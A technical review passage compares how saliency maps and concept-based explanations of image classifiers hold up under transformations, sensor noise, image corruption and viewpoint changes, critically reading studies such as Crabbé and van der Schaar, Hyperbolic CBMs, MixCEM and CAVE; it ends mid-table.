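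Neither family is clearly better. Integrated Gradients passes exactly with a black baseline but may fail with a patterned one, and a CAV passes exactly after pooling but may fail before it. However, a uniform baseline usually has no drawback for the user, whereas an invariant layer no longer encodes the position of the headlights, and there are few such layers.

### Seven datasets, three of them images

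Crabbé and van der Schaar tested these predictions on seven datasets:

| Data | Transformations | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings (ECG) | 187 shifts in time | convolutional |
| Molecules (Mutagenicity) | reordering the atoms | graph network |
| 3D point clouds (ModelNet40) | reordering the points | Deep Set |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | reordering the words | bag of words |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 100 shifts of up to 9 pixels each way | convolutional |
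| Small photographs (CIFAR100) | quarter turns and reflections | WideResNet |
| Larger photographs (STL10) | quarter turns and reflections | WideResNet |

The first five networks are exactly invariant. The two WideResNets start with a strong bias towards invariance but can lose some of it during training. FashionMNIST is therefore the only image dataset on which the strict test applies, and that part of the evidence comes from 500 small grayscale images of clothing.

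The concept results matched the proofs, with CAV and CAR invariant on invariant layers but not on equivariant ones. For the image datasets, Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that follow from the class label, such as "shoe" or "vehicle". A probe for "shoe" performs nearly the same task as the classifier, so it may be easier to keep stable than a probe for "striped" or "headlight".

Among the saliency methods, GradientSHAP and Feature Permutation, which replaces input values at random, failed repeatedly. In five examples of failure on FashionMNIST, the cosine similarity between GradientSHAP's realigned maps ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. Crabbé and van der Schaar blame random baselines and recommend invariant ones. But they also say they used a baseline of zero wherever a method required one, so part of the failure may come from the random points GradientSHAP picks along its path, which could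 change its map even when the image isn't shifted.

They also tested the STL10-trained network on CINIC-10, a dataset with similar classes but different images. Under 90-degree rotations and reflections, the average equivariance score was 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift (which compares activations with those for a baseline), and 0.81 for GradientSHAP.

The paper's closest numerical parallel for concepts comes from methods that explain a prediction by pointing to training pictures. One of them, Representation Similarity, multiplies the explained image's activations by those of each training picture and adds up the products. This is a linear probe without a threshold, and the same proof applies to it. On CINIC-10, its invariance score was 0.64 on an early equivariant layer and 0.98 on the layer labelled invariant. SimplEx, which describes an image as a mixture of training pictures,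 varied much less between these layers, scoring 0.83 and 0.87. According to the network's description, the "invariant" layer comes just before pooling, where activations still have positions, which may be why SimplEx gained so little. Methods that use only the network's loss, a measure of its error, require no choice of layer and scored 0.99.

Agreement scores for saliency maps and concept explanations are not directly comparable. The agreement expected by chance is near 0 for unrelated saliency maps with positive and negative values, but it can be well above half for yes-or-no answers about concepts.

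### Networks that are only almost invariant

Most classifiers learn to tolerate shifts and rotations from their training images, with no guarantee of exact invariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed a WideResNet through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. They also removed the global pooling from the networks that classify heartbeats and clothes, so that the next layer had a separate weight for each position. They trained one version on randomly shifted examples. This version's predictions were also almost invariant, but the saliency methods became much less equivariant.

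The chain rule explains how this can happen. Write the difference between the two scores as ε(x) = f(Px) − f(x). Differentiating gives

Pᵀ∇f(Px) − ∇f(x) = ∇ε(x).

The left side is the change in the gradient map after realignment. Training on shifted images keeps ε small, but ε can still oscillate rapidly enough to have a large gradient.

A concept probe uses no gradients and has a margin around its decision boundary, so it should tolerate a network that is only approximately invariant better than a saliency method does. Consistent with this, Crabbé and van der Schaar report that scores dropped most noticeably for saliency methods. The two kinds of explanation have different levels of chance agreement, which may account for some of that gap. The expectation also depends on the layer being probed, because almost identical outputs do not imply almost identical activations in earlier layers.

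They advise against assuming that explanations degrade in proportion to the network's invariance. A method that passes on an exactly invariant network may fail on a nearly invariant one, and most networks that a user is likely to explain are nearly invariant.

If a network has separate weights for each position, its saliency maps may change after a shift because the network uses different evidence, not only because of the explanation method. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) interprets the change this way. It measures how similar a network's saliency maps remain under transformations to test whether the network decides consistently, and it separately measures how much the network's scores and probabilities change.

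### Averaging over the transformations

A user who has to work with an equivariant layer can repair a concept probe by averaging. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply the explanation e to all transformed copies of the image and take the mean:

e_avg(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx), summed over all g in the group G.

This is invariant because replacing x with kx, where k is also in G, changes the terms to e(gkx). As g runs through the group, so does gk, in a different order, so the sum stays the same.

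For a concept, the average is the share of transformed copies in which the probe finds it. An average of 0.6 for "shoe" means the probe finds a shoe in 60% of the shifted copies. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that are invariant by design and recommend averaging only when no such method is available.

The formula has to be changed for saliency maps, because averaging the maps of shifted images would smear the highlighted headlights across the picture. Moving each map back before averaging gives the mean of g⁻¹·e(gx), which is equivariant by the same reordering argument.

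Larger groups require more computation. A concept probe needs one pass through the network for each transformed copy, so the full average takes 8 passes for quarter turns and reflections and 187 for the heartbeats. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps along the path needs 5,000 gradient computations for 100 shifts. A cloud of 1,000 points has too many orderings for a full average, so the user has to sample them.

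For the heartbeat and clothing data, Crabbé and van der Schaar drew transformations at random without repeats. The invariance score rose steadily with the number of draws and reached 1 when they had used the whole set. The proof does not quite cover the clothing result, because shifts of 0 to 9 pixels on a padded image 48 pixels wide do not form a group. A shift of 5 followed by one of 6 gives a shift of 11, which is outside the set. A strict guarantee would require all 48 × 48 = 2,304 shifts.

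CAR's score rose faster than CAV's. Crabbé and van der Schaar give no reason, but CAR may have been more consistent across copies from the start. If a probe finds the concept in a share p of the copies, an average over n random copies has a typical error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). A probe that finds the concept in half the copies therefore needs almost three times as many draws to reach the same error as one that finds it in 90%. Before fitting CAR, they compressed the activations to their 10 main directions of variation, which probably discarded some information about position. They describe no such step for CAV.

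Averaging explanations over transformed versions of an image makes sense only if the network is invariant to those transformations. If a classifier recognises a car from its headlights but the car's mirror image from the wheels, the average highlights both parts and describes neither prediction. Jiao and colleagues object more generally that changing the explanation does not stop the network from relying on different evidence, so they train the network instead.

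*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds the symmetry into the concept reader, an autoencoder trained to map the activations of every transformed copy of an image to those of one reference version. The features it finds therefore hardly depend on the transformation, and separate matrices describe how the activations change with it. *DAVE* (2026) builds the symmetry into saliency maps for vision transformers. It uses only small spatial transformations, which leave predictions roughly constant, and suppresses the parts of the map that do not move with the image.

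### Noise, light and viewpoint

Sensor noise lies outside the framework of Crabbé and van der Schaar because it is irreversible and because no useful classifier can be exactly invariant to it. Adding the right pattern turns any photograph into any other, so a network that was exactly invariant to all added patterns would give every photograph the same score. A useful classifier can be approximately invariant to noise, but gradients did badly when invariance was only approximate.

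A shift test is also a poor substitute for a noise test. On heartbeat data, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared each example's equivariance score with its max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation under small perturbations. The two were only loosely correlated, with coefficients from −0.62 for Integrated Gradients to −0.23 for a method that removes one input value at a time.

The argument does apply to one simple kind of lighting change. Suppose a network first divides each photograph by its average brightness. Multiplying all pixels by a factor a then leaves its output unchanged, so f(ax) = f(x), and the chain rule gives ∇f(ax) = ∇f(x)/a. The gradient map is rescaled but keeps its pattern, and gradient × input does not change at all. A concept probe on any layer after the division is also invariant, even without pooling. These results no longer hold when bright pixels reach the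 camera's maximum value, or when the lamp moves and the shadows move with it.

A new viewpoint reveals hidden surfaces, so it is not a symmetry of the image. The point clouds in the experiment contain three-dimensional shapes, but Crabbé and van der Schaar reordered the points and did not rotate the objects. Rotating them would have been a first step towards testing changes in viewpoint.

### MACE against Grad-CAM

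Three years earlier, in *MACE*, Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) had compared concept maps with saliency maps under noise and lighting changes. MACE is an add-on to a trained network that learns ten concepts for each class without labels. For each concept, it produces a map of where the concept appears in the image and a relevance score for how much it contributes to the class. Their main network was VGG16, fine-tuned on about 400 pictures of each of ten kinds of animal.

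Kumar and colleagues changed the brightness or contrast of an image, added random noise or rotated it, and computed MACE, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps before and after. They turned each map into a mask by keeping the cells above a threshold, which they varied from 0.3 to 0.7, and computed the Jaccard overlap between the masks from before and after the change. They plot the overlaps as curves without listing the values, and conclude that the popular methods are not robust, since even minimal noise visibly changes their explanations.

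MACE's maps should be steadier than Grad-CAM's under noise because MACE learns its weights once and then keeps them fixed. Both methods add up weighted channels of the last convolutional layer, but noise can change Grad-CAM's weights in VGG16, which has further nonlinear layers after its last convolution. Any advantage for MACE would then come from its fixed weights rather than its use of concepts.

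The overlap score also favours large masks. Two masks score about 0.05 by chance if each covers a tenth of the image, and about 0.82 if each covers nine tenths. Kumar and colleagues discarded a concept for its size only if it covered 95% of the image on average, and they note that background concepts often had very high relevance. Masks of equal area would have made the comparison fairer. They don't mention realigning the maps after rotation. Nor do they mention excluding images whose predicted class changed, although they require explanations to be stable only when the model's output stays much the same.

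The comparison covers where the concepts are in the image, but not whether their relevance scores or order of importance stay the same. It is therefore closer to comparing two kinds of saliency map than to comparing a saliency map with a ranked list of concepts.

### Newer studies, one family at a time

More recent work tends to test only saliency maps or only concept explanations under changes such as noise and rotation, or to combine the two without testing such changes. Sarkar and colleagues measured noise robustness only for class activation maps. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) uses concepts to explain why an image belongs to one class and not another. Its explanations were somewhat sensitive to Gaussian noise and to rotations of 10 and 180 degrees, and it leaves brightness to future work. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026)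 compares the concepts active in clean and corrupted images, but only between two concept-based models.

*TraNCE* (2025) applied noise, rotation and warping to images and scored the faithfulness of a method that discovers concepts in a network's activations. Warping changed the score by less than 5%, but it could change the explanation a user sees by producing ambiguous concepts and attaching the wrong example pictures to a class.

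*Visual-TCAV* (2024) and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) both draw a saliency map for each concept, so they would suit a direct comparison well. *Visual-TCAV* tests stability by removing some of a concept's example pictures or adding unrelated ones, but leaves the explained photographs unchanged. *ConEx* evaluates faithfulness, segmentation and the quality of the concepts.

No published study seems to have scored saliency maps and concept importance for the same classifier on the same noisy or relit photographs, though one may exist. The experiment would need few resources. ImageNet-C supplies the corrupted photographs, and one pretrained network could supply Grad-CAM maps, Integrated Gradients maps and concept sensitivities for each clean photograph and its corrupted version, provided the network gives both the same label. The similarity between explanations of different photographs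 of the same class could again serve as the floor for both saliency maps and concept explanations.

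## Concept bottleneck models under image corruption

The methods described so far use concepts to explain networks that classify images without them. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead predicts how strongly each concept is present and then computes the class from those predictions alone. For the dusk photograph, the explanation can list the numbers the model used, without a gradient or a separate explanation program that could introduce errors. But a neural network still predicts the concepts from grainy pixels, so noise can change these predictions as it can change any other activations.

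### From image to concepts to class

The first stage, g, turns an image x into concept scores c = g(x), usually between 0 and 1. The second stage is often a simple weighted sum, which gives class j the score

sⱼ = bⱼ + Σ wⱼₖcₖ,

where wⱼₖ is the weight of concept k for class j and bⱼ is a constant. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels and meets the first stage's mistakes only when the model is in use. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's predictions, so it can give less weight to concepts that the first stage predicts badly. If all the training photographs are clean, however, it learns nothing about which concepts fail in poor light. Joint training adjusts both stages at once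 to reduce the class error plus λ times the concept error. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary network whose "concepts" have names but no meaning.

All three need photographs with concept labels, which are expensive. Label-free models get their concepts from a language model instead. In the recipe that *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* follows, GPT-3 receives each class name and lists its identifying features, the broader categories it belongs to and the things people usually see around it. For a tench, a freshwater fish, the last list includes a pond, a net and a rod. A program then removes long descriptions, near-copies of class names and near-duplicates. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the final model has 613 concepts.

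Many label-free models score these concepts with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions to turn images and texts into comparable vectors. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of the concept's description. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses CLIP only to help learn weights that convert another network's activations into concept scores.

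Concept scores can be stable under image corruption and still be wrong. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak et al., 2025) shows that CLIP sometimes scores absent concepts as present and present ones as absent. If CLIP detects a net in every photograph of a tench, clean or grainy, the explanation will pass any stability test but misdescribe the photographs that contain no net. The class score does depend on the "net" score, but the "net" score doesn't reliably indicate whether a net is present.

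### How a concept error reaches the class

An error in a concept score changes each class score by the error times the concept's weight for that class. For a switch from "car" to "truck", only the difference between the concept's weights for those two classes matters. In the following invented example, a concept is active if its score is above 0.5, and the "car" score minus the "truck" score is the weighted sum of the concept scores, minus 3.

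| Concept | Weight for "car" minus weight for "truck" | Score at noon | Score at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low roof | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Headlight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Number plate | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wet road | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The model's lead for "car" falls from 0.79 at noon to 0.68 at dusk, so the label stays "car". But the active concepts change from "low roof", "headlight" and "number plate" to "low roof" and "wet road", a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. If grain had instead lowered "low roof" from 0.9 to 0.6 and left the other noon scores unchanged, the same three concepts would be active as at noon, but the lead would be −0.41 and the label would be "truck".

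A list that ranks concepts by contribution, meaning weight times score, would work better in both cases. "Low roof" would be far ahead of the other concepts at noon and at dusk, and its contribution would visibly shrink when the label changed. Much of the instability in a list of active concepts may therefore come from concepts that the second stage hardly uses.

Small errors can still add up. Suppose 600 concepts each have a weight difference of 0.05 and an error of 0.1. If the errors have random signs, their combined effect on the lead is typically about 0.12. If they all favour "truck", the combined effect is 3.0. Fog or darkness affects the whole photograph and could easily produce errors that favour the same class. A second stage that sets most weights to zero limits how much these errors can add up.

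Zhang, Barry and Brandao tested the second stage separately by corrupting the concept scores instead of the images. They randomly selected up to 50% of the concepts and moved each score to a random value on the other side of 0.5. They compared logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, with a classifier that stores one list of expected concepts per class and chooses the class whose list is closest to the scores. The second classifier was slightly less accurate on clean scores (76.0% against 76.5% for birds) but kept more of its accuracy on all three datasets as the corruption increased. They suggest that a weighted sum amplifies errors in heavily weighted concepts, while any single error has only a small effect on the distance calculation.

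This makes the label more robust, but not the explanation. At 50% corruption, half of the concepts have switched between present and absent, regardless of the label. Random switches also only roughly approximate the effects of a bad photograph, in which related concepts such as "headlight" and "grille" would probably be misdetected together.

### Concept stability on CIFAR-100-C

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* directly tests whether the same concepts stay active when an image is corrupted. The test uses CIFAR-100-C, which applies Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions to CIFAR-100 photographs at five severities. It measures the Jaccard overlap between the concepts active for the clean photograph and those active for its corrupted copy.

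At the mildest severity, the overlap for a label-free baseline fell as low as 0.3 under noise. The paper's model scored about 0.3 higher than the baseline on average across the corruption types. At the highest severity, it still averaged above 0.7 over all 15 corruptions, roughly 0.35 higher than the baseline. This gap is a fairer comparison than 0.3 against 0.7, because 0.3 is the baseline's lowest score under light noise, while 0.7 is an average that includes gentler corruptions such as brightness changes.

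The two models decide differently whether a concept is active. The baseline compares the image's cosine similarity to the concept with a threshold. The hyperbolic model places images and concepts in a curved space where each concept has a cone around it. General concepts such as "vehicle" have wide cones, and specific ones such as "sports car" have narrow cones. The activation of concept i is

aᵢ = max(0, η − φᵢ/ωᵢ),

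where φᵢ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, ωᵢ is half the cone's opening angle, and η sets how far out an image may lie and still count. A smaller η is stricter.

Suppose η is 1.5, and the photograph of the car lies 30 degrees from the axis of "vehicle", whose half-angle is 60 degrees, and 20 degrees from the axis of "sports car", whose half-angle is 20 degrees. The activations are 1.0 for "vehicle" and 0.5 for "sports car". If grain adds 12 degrees to both angles, the activations fall to 0.8 and 0. The explanation loses "sports car" but keeps "vehicle", so it is less specific but still correct. In practice, the concepts are less orderly. On scene photographs at the strictest setting, a specific concept's parent was active only 17% of the time, compared with 8% for the baseline.

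The wide cones may also inflate the overlap. With the constants given in the paper, the broadest concepts that pass its filter for overly general terms have a half-angle of about 70 degrees. Even at a strict η of 1.2, such a concept is active for any image within about 83 degrees of its axis. If every photograph activated the same 50 broad concepts and ten others specific to its content, two unrelated photographs would have an overlap of at least 50/70, or 0.71. Two random sets of 60 concepts from the 613 would have an expected overlap of only about 0.05. The real proportion of broad concepts may be much lower, but a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between clean photographs of different classes.

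To make the comparison fair, the paper thresholds the baseline so that it has the same average number of active concepts as the hyperbolic model. This rules out the explanation that one model always lists more concepts, but the two lists can still differ in length for a given photograph, and the baseline's list can still change length under noise. If noise lowered all similarity scores by the same amount, a fixed threshold could cut the list from 60 concepts to 20. The overlap would then be 0.33 even though the order of the concepts hadn't changed. Taking the top 60 concepts for each photograph would show whether the order itself is unstable.

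The description of the test also doesn't mention keeping only images whose predicted label stayed the same. This matters most at high severities, because the paper calls severity 3 the tipping point for accuracy. Many labels have probably changed by severity 5, so a high overlap there is not clearly a good result. However, the hyperbolic model classified more accurately under 13 of the 15 corruptions, which suggests that its concept scores kept useful information. Some of its advantage may come from the underlying network, which learned from captions differently. The paper separates the effects of the network and the cones when testing whether parent concepts are active, but not when testing stability.

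The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest. An ordinary label-free bottleneck can lose most of its active concepts under light noise, and how many it loses appears to depend on how the model decides that a concept is active. It remains unclear how much of that difference reflects better explanations.

### Changing concepts in generated images

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, used image generators because a real photograph has no control for switching a concept on or off. An image generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. The researchers added a layer to each generator that let them read and switch individual concepts before it drew the picture. They then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with a post-hoc bottleneck, which scores concepts using concept vectors in the same pretrained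 network. They kept only pictures on which both models initially agreed.

The tests covered CUB, with 200 bird species and 15 selected concepts, and RIVAL-10, with ten everyday classes and 18 concepts. One kind of change switched one to ten concepts. The other, which the paper calls a "geometric" perturbation, added noise to the latent code. "Geometric" here refers to movement through the generator's space of possible images, not to camera movement. A small step in that space might alter a bird's posture, its plumage and the branch behind it together.

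Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured three effects. The concept flip rate is the average number of concepts that change between present and absent. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes. Decision function sensitivity is the average length of the change in the bottleneck's concept scores,

DFS = average of ‖r(x̃) − r(x)‖,

where r is the first stage of the bottleneck, x the original picture and x̃ the altered one. Despite its name, the concept flip rate says nothing about the explanation that a user of the bottleneck would see, because it counts concepts in the generator. Only the third measure looks at the bottleneck's own concepts.

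| Data and change | Concept flip rate | Predictions changed, ResNet-50 | Predictions changed, bottleneck | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, latent noise 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| CUB, latent noise 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
| CUB, 5 concepts switched | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| RIVAL-10, latent noise 0.8 | 8.36 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.93 |
| RIVAL-10, 10 concepts switched | 10 | 6.22% | 6.13% | 5.20 |

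On RIVAL-10, the strongest latent noise switched more than eight of the 18 concepts on average, yet almost every picture kept its label, so a stable label does not guarantee stable concepts, at least in the generator. On CUB, the weakest noise switched fewer than one concept for every two pictures, but over a quarter of the labels changed. Telling a car from a dog tolerates more concept errors than telling two sparrows apart.

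The bottleneck changed its prediction more often than ResNet-50 at all nine strengths tested on CUB, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the tests used five random subsets of 200 pictures, which may overlap. On RIVAL-10, the two models changed their predictions almost equally often.

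Zhang, Hu and colleagues then made RIVAL-10 harder by adding ten similar classes. At a latent noise strength of 0.3, the bottleneck model was now more stable, changing 6.1% of its predictions compared with 8.0% for ResNet-50. They conclude that bottlenecks help most when classes resemble each other. But when they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the bottleneck model changed more of its predictions (10.0%) than the ordinary network did (6.7%). The results on CUB, whose classes are very similar, also contradict that conclusion. The results better support the paper's more cautious conclusion that a bottleneck does not uniformly improve robustness.

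DFS tracks changes in prediction more closely than the other concept measure does. On CUB, latent noise of 0.5 switches fewer concepts than deliberately switching five does, but it changes the bottleneck's scores more and changes more labels. But DFS depends on the scale of the concept scores, just as max-sensitivity depends on the scale of a saliency map. Dividing the change in scores by the typical distance between the scores of two unrelated images would make DFS comparable across models.

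These experiments also do not show how a bottleneck responds to a nuisance, meaning a change that should not affect the label. If latent noise turns one species of sparrow into another, the label should change. Adding ordinary sensor noise to the generated images would avoid this ambiguity, and the generator's concepts would then provide a fixed reference.

### When concept scores carry more than the concept

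A score named "headlight" may contain information that has little to do with headlights, a problem called leakage. Suppose joint training leads a model to give headlights a score of 0.91 on vans and 0.95 on sports cars. A person reading the explanation would take both scores to mean "present", but a second stage that weights the score heavily can use the difference to tell the two classes apart. Leakage makes the explanation incomplete and the prediction fragile, since image grain that shifts the score by 0.04 could change the predicted class without changing the list of active concepts.

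Some models are designed to allow leakage, because people rarely label every concept that a task needs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several models on CUB with only a quarter of its 112 concepts. A plain bottleneck reached 56.5% accuracy, while a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector with room for extra image information, reached 74.4%.

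The extra information becomes a problem when the image is noisy. A bottleneck lets a person correct a concept by hand, such as by telling the model that a headlight is present in the dusk photograph. In a plain bottleneck, the correction replaces the noisy score with a fixed value. Once every concept has been corrected, nothing from the noisy image remains, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that accuracy was the same as on clean images. In a concept embedding model, the correction only chooses between a vector for "present" and one for "absent", and the model computes both from the noisy image. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, accuracy stayed well below its clean level even after every correction, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

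Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for all images, and an image-specific part r(x). It uses

fixed part + (1 − H(p)) · r(x),

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for p = 0.5. At p = 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the image-specific part, at p = 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at p = 0.5 it keeps none. This works because noise tends to make concept predictions less certain. A model that is confidently wrong about a noisy image would keep the harmful part.

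After corrections on noisy images, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than the concept embedding model, with the largest gain on animal photographs with labels for only a tenth of the concepts. The benefit was smaller without corrections. On the reduced version of CUB with 5% noise, MixCEM classified 29.7% of photographs correctly and the concept embedding model 24.1%, although both had scored about 74% on clean photographs. Because accuracy fell so far, a stability test restricted to photographs whose predictions did not change would have to discard many of them.

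Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured accuracy after corrections, not whether the concept list stays the same, but their result still affects how to read such a list. If noise in a photograph changes the predicted label but not the concepts, the cause may be information that the explanation does not show.

Noise can also enter through the training labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues found that even moderate label errors harm accuracy, interpretability and the effectiveness of corrections. The model learns from these errors during training, so cleaner photographs cannot remove their effects.

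### Making the concept layer steadier

Hu and colleagues designed a model for medical images in which the most important concepts should stay nearly the same when the image changes. They add Gaussian noise to the model's internal representation of the image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct clean data from noisy data. They compute the concept scores from the result and repeat the process several times. The diffusion model is meant to remove the disturbance in the original image along with the added noise.

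They aim to guarantee an overlap between the top k concepts before and after an image is altered, but their main results report the relative change in the whole list of concept values, ‖c₂ − c₁‖/‖c₁‖. They call this a "faithfulness score", although it measures only stability. The table gives the score for the strongest alteration tested, which changes each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The middle column shows their model without the denoising procedure.

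| Images | Label-free bottleneck | New model, no denoising | New model, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Lung scans (Covid19-CT) | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Retinal scans (OCT2017) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The improvement is large for skin lesions and almost absent for lung scans. It comes from the denoising, since without it the new model was less stable than the ordinary bottleneck on three of the four datasets. Hu and colleagues used perturbations optimised to disturb the model. Real sensor noise is probably less harmful, and a denoiser may handle it better, but they didn't test this. Part of the baseline's instability also coincided with changed diagnoses, since its accuracy on skin lesions fell from 93.6% to 88.7%.

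There is a more basic problem with what these concepts explain. To preserve accuracy, the model gives its final layer both the image features f and the concept scores Wf, where W is the matrix of learned weights that turns features into concepts. If A and B are the final layer's weights for the two parts, the class scores (leaving out constants) are

Af + BWf = (A + BW)f.

A final layer that applied the weights A + BW directly to the image features, without using the concepts, would give exactly the same class scores. The concept list can therefore become much steadier without showing what the diagnosis depends on. This objection does not apply to a strict bottleneck, where A is zero, though accuracy may fall.

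One can also train the first stage to react less to noise by adding a penalty for the change in concept scores, ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖², where δ is random noise. For a concept score that is a weighted sum of pixels, w·x, independent noise of standard deviation σ gives an average penalty of σ²‖w‖², so training favours small weights. Small weights can still give a high score to a large, high-contrast feature such as the outline of a car, but not to a faint scratch, so the penalty makes small and faint concepts harder to detect. The training objective still has to include the concept error, because a first stage that gave every image the same scores would have no penalty.

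Stability under random noise offers a concept bottleneck model limited protection against an attacker, who can search for a small change to the image that alters the predicted concepts without changing the predicted class.

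## Concepts and changes of viewpoint

When a car turns from facing the camera to showing its side, one headlight disappears, a door comes into view, and light falls on the remaining parts at another angle. A denoiser can restore a headlight obscured by sensor noise, but it cannot restore one that has turned out of sight. Because the visible parts differ, a correct explanation has to change in part, so simply comparing explanations from before and after the turn is not enough to judge whether they are good.

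### What should persist when the car turns

Suppose a classifier relies on the headlight, grille, bonnet and front door of a car photographed from the front left, and on the tail light, boot lid, rear window and front door when the same car is photographed from the rear left. The two lists share one of seven parts, a Jaccard overlap of 0.14, although both may be right. If we keep only the parts visible in both photographs, each list contains just "front door" and the overlap is 1. But to know which parts are visible, we need the car's shape and its pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera). Realigning a saliency map after a rotation within the image plane needed only the angle.

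Parts that stay in view may also change in importance. If the headlights are hidden, for example, the network may depend more on the door. But each concept should still match the same place on the object. A concept that responds to the front wheel in one photograph should respond to the front wheel in the next, and to nothing if that wheel is hidden. A list of concept names can't reveal a failure of this kind, because the list stays the same when a "wheel" concept switches from the front wheel to the back one.

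### Neural object volumes and CAVE

Pham, Jesslen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning*, build this match into the classifier. Their model, CAVE, gives each class a simple three-dimensional shape with feature vectors on its surface, called a neural object volume. It extends NOVUM, an earlier classifier that used cuboids. The CAVE preprint, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, kept the cuboids, while the final version uses ellipsoids. The model works as follows:

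1. A ResNet-50 with extra upsampling layers turns a photograph of 640 by 800 pixels into a grid of 80 by 100 feature vectors, each scaled to length 1.
2. The volume for "car" has about 1,000 points on its surface, each with a feature vector of its own.
3. During training, the car's pose determines where each visible surface point lands in the photograph. Training pulls the point's vector and the image feature at that spot together. It pushes the vector away from those of distant points on the car, other classes and the background. Hidden points take no part.
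4. After training, a clustering algorithm sorts the points of each class into 20 groups with similar vectors. The average vector of each group is a concept.
5. For a new photograph, the model finds the best-matching concept for each image feature and adds up the matches for each class.

The score for class y is

s_y = Σᵢ maxⱼ fᵢ · hⱼ,

where fᵢ is the image feature in grid cell i and hⱼ is concept j of class y. The sum covers only the cells whose best match belongs to that class. If three cells match "car" concepts with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth matches a "bus" concept with 0.6, "car" scores 2.4 and "bus" 0.6.

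This sum doesn't depend on where a match occurs, and the model doesn't need the pose of a new photograph. Parts such as headlights and doors add to the sum only when they are visible. The drawback is that the sum doesn't measure whether the parts fit together. A car with its wheels on the roof could score almost as well as a normal one, though each feature also depends somewhat on its surroundings, which could lower the score. The three-dimensional shape affects the answer only through training.

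To show a concept in the photograph, Pham and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back towards the pixels. The standard rules lose or misplace some of the score in this architecture, so the researchers add a rule for the matching step. It divides a cell's relevance among the feature channels in proportion to their contributions to the match, keeping the total the same. If two channels contribute 0.6 and 0.2, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. The list of matches is therefore an exact account of the model's last step, as in a strict concept bottleneck, but the highlighted pixels still depend on the tracing method.

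### Measuring consistency on the object's surface

To test whether a concept stays in the same place on the object, Pham and colleagues project its highlighted pixels onto a CAD model, a digital model of the object made of small triangles. They turn the CAD model to match the pose in the photograph, and each triangle collects the relevance of the pixels that fall on it. If Ω(x) is the resulting list of triangle totals for image x, the 3D consistency score is

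3D-C = 1 − ½ · average of ‖Ω(x) − Ω(x′)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences and the average covers pairs of photographs of the same class that contain the concept. Each relevance map sums to 1. Suppose one photograph puts 0.7 of a concept's relevance on the front wheel and 0.3 on the bumper, and another puts 0.4 and 0.6 there. The differences add up to 0.6 and the pair scores 0.7, which is the share of relevance that the two photographs place on the same triangles.

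This score does not correct for visibility. If half the photographs were taken from the left and half from the right, a concept that always highlights the front wheel facing the camera would average only about 0.5. A left view and a right view score 0 together because the two wheels consist of different triangles. Differences between classes are therefore hard to interpret. CAVE scores 0.80 for television monitors, which people usually photograph from the front, but 0.24 for bicycles and 0.17 for boats.

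The score also doesn't require a concept to be specific. A "concept" that covered the whole visible car evenly would score as high as the overlap between the visible surfaces, which is large for similar views. The experiments include neither this whole-object baseline nor a random one.

### Which concepts stay in place

The next table gives the final 3D consistency scores, where higher is better. ICE and CRAFT find concepts by breaking down the activations of a trained network, here NOVUM. TesNet classifies an image by comparing its patches with learned example patches. Pascal3D+ has 12 classes of rigid objects, and ImageNet3D has 189 usable classes. The occluded set contains Pascal3D+ objects that are partly covered, and OOD-CV contains photographs with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings or weather.

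| Method | Pascal3D+ | ImageNet3D | Occluded Pascal3D+ | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
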